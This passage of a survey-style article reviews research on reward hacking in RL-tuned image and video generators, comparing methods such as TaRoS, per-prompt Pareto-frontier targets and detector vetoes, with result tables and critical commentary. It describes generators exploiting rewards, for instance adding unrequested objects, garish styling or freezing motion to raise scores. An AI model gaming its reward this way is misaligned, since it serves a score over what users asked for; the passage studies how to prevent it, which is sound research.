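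The researchers tuned Wan2.1-1.3B with VideoReward and with the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a general judge. The scores in the table come from VBench.

| Training | Judge | Spatial relationships | Imaging quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | – | 68.08 | 67.65 | 79.58 |
| DanceGRPO | VideoReward | 62.89 | 66.61 | 79.46 |
| DanceGRPO | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.34 | 67.31 | 79.72 |
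| TaRoS | VideoReward | 67.16 | 67.92 | 79.84 |
| TaRoS | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.78 | 67.83 | 79.90 |
| TaRoS | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.00 | 68.49 | 80.56 |

The totals are all within about one point of each other, and the paper gives no margins of error. Some individual scores changed more. DanceGRPO with VideoReward lowered the total by only 0.12 but the spatial relationships score by more than 5 points. TaRoS, also using VideoReward, avoided most of that loss. The paper doesn't list dynamic degree for this generator, so these scores can't show whether TaRoS prevents the motion shortcuts that partly motivated it.

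Switching to the 72B judge delayed saturation, and TaRoS delayed it further, though the researchers expect saturation to return with long enough training. They prefer the larger judge because it scored real videos of different subjects consistently. Its scores had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation relative to the mean) of 3.4, compared with up to 55.84 for VideoReward. But low variation is an ambiguous sign, because a judge that gave every video an 8 would have no variation and would be useless for GRPO.

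In a user study, 65 people each judged 20 pairs of videos. For visual quality, they preferred TaRoS in 52% of responses and the untuned generator in 17%, and rated the two about equal in the rest. The results were similar for motion and text alignment. The participants did not compare TaRoS with DanceGRPO, so the study supports the training as a whole but does not show whether the changing weights helped.

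### A separate target for each prompt

Ba and colleagues think the main problem is that rewards have different ceilings for different prompts. A good image for one prompt may never score as high as a good image for another, so pushing both towards the same high score can force the first into exploits. They present this as a flaw in the common loss

L = C − (w_1 · R_1 + … + w_K · R_K)

where C is a constant for all prompts. But C disappears from the gradient, so its value makes no difference to training. The real weakness is that this loss never tells the generator to stop.

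Their method gives each prompt its own stopping point. Before training, the generator makes 50 images for the prompt, and four rewards score them. The targets are the images on the Pareto frontier. An image is on the frontier if no other image scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. During training, optimal transport pairs new images that fall short of the frontier with points on it, keeping the total squared distance between their scores as small as possible. Training then reduces that distance. An image that already matches its prompt well but looks dull can therefore move towards a target with a similar balance of scores.

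A frontier can include exploits. In the apple example, the garish image is on the frontier because no other image matches its preference score. The melting plate is also on the frontier, but the correct image is not, because the melting plate scores higher on both rewards. Collecting the targets before training reduces this risk, since the untuned generator has not yet learned the exploits, but it also restricts the targets to what that generator can already produce.

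The full method therefore also drops rewards that GPT-4o blames for visible damage, which left only ICT and HP. Training then switched to new targets taken from the best current images. Ba and colleagues counted how many test images scored higher than the untuned generator's on all four rewards, and how many scored lower on all four.

| Training | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|
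| Weighted sum of four rewards (2:3:2:3) | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Precomputed frontier, all rewards kept | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Precomputed frontier, damaging rewards dropped | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| Full method | 17.1% | 2.4% |

The frontier did worse than an ordinary weighted sum until the researchers removed HPS and CLIP. Much of the improvement therefore came from using fewer rewards, which counts against the idea that combining rewards prevents hacking by itself. The full method's images beat the untuned generator's on CLIP, one of the dropped rewards, only 43.6% of the time.

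Human judgements are more favourable. Annotators preferred the full method to the weighted sum in 79.6% of comparisons, and to a merger of four separately tuned models in 74.2%. Three scores not used in training also rose slightly. PickScore, for example, rose from 22.74 to 22.82, whereas the weighted sum lowered it to 22.68.

*POCA* (2026) applies a similar idea to GRPO for text in images. It treats images on the frontier as good examples and images that beat no other as bad ones. The rest have no effect on training. Li, Woo and colleagues report that in their language-model experiments, Ba and colleagues' method collapsed much as simply adding the rewards did, so it isn't clear that such methods solve the problem of easy rewards.

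### Using a detector as a veto

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show how each added reward can bring its own exploit. They tuned the image generator FLUX.2-dev, starting with a preference reward trained on about five million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images without knowing which model made them. When trained on this reward alone, the generator produced generic decoration and sometimes left out requested content.

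They then added a checklist of yes/no questions about the content requested in the prompt. The generator began adding extra objects that made the requested ones easier to recognise. For a prompt describing toys formed only by the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

A third reward, for leaving out unrequested content, removed some of these additions but also stripped detail from backgrounds that needed it. The researchers therefore applied it only to prompts that called for strict adherence. They then examined 205 of the tuned generator's failures and found garbled text and a drift towards photographs, even when a prompt asked for an illustration. They built a detector for each fault and tried two ways of using the detectors. One rewarded the generator for avoiding the faults. The other was a veto that removed any positive preference credit from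 an image with a detected fault but added no reward for a clean image.

Two vision-language models compared the results with the untuned generator's images on 1,000 prompts. The table gives the tuned generator's win rates.

| Rewards used in training | Gemini-3.5-flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference + checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% |
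| The same + constraints on all prompts | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| The same + constraints on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 56.2% |
| The last recipe + detectors as a reward | 52.6% | 47.3% |
| The last recipe + detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |

Neither the preference reward nor the checklist clearly improved the generator alone, but together they did. This is the strongest evidence here that two rewards can correct each other. Rewarding the generator for satisfying the detectors then undid much of the gain, while the veto preserved it. This loss fits the researchers' argument that an extra reward gives the generator another target to exploit.

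The veto did not raise the overall win rate compared with using no detectors, but more of the wins came from clean text and from following the prompt. Each recipe had only one training run, and the researchers chose the best checkpoint on the same 1,000 prompts.

The quality of the preference reward still mattered when it was combined with other rewards. The recipe without detectors won 53.7% of comparisons with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all of them. This is close to the experiment needed to settle whether more accurate reward models train better generators, but it covers images rather than video, relies on an AI judge and doesn't follow the runs past their best checkpoints.

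People on Arena also compared the tuned generators blind. FLUX.2-dev's score rose from 1,133 to 1,190 with the three rewards, and to 1,202 after the researchers averaged the weights of that version and the one with the veto. The 69-point gain corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original. People therefore preferred the generator tuned with combined rewards to the original, but the Arena results don't include one trained on the preference reward alone.

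### Exploits that rewards disagree about

Combining rewards works best against an exploit that raises one score but clearly lowers another. For example, HPS penalises missing backgrounds, and an object detector penalises inaccurate objects. Combining rewards did little against broken objects until Hong and colleagues added a reward that detected them.

The same reasoning suggests that some popular combinations would not preserve motion in video. When Fu and colleagues' training on HPSv3 removed nearly all the movement, VideoReward's motion quality score still rose. Adding that score to the reward would probably have made the loss of movement worse. WorldAlign's questions about whether the subject moves as intended are a better choice, since a frozen subject fails them.

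The number of rewards therefore matters less than whether some of them fall when the generator exploits another. A developer can test this by training on one reward until the output gets visibly worse, then checking which other scores fall. The test only covers exploits that someone has noticed, as do Ban and colleagues' detectors. The comparisons here provide little evidence that combining rewards prevents other exploits, because most of them use the best checkpoint or a short run. They show that training on combined rewards can go further before the generator deteriorates, but not that it can continue indefinitely without deterioration.
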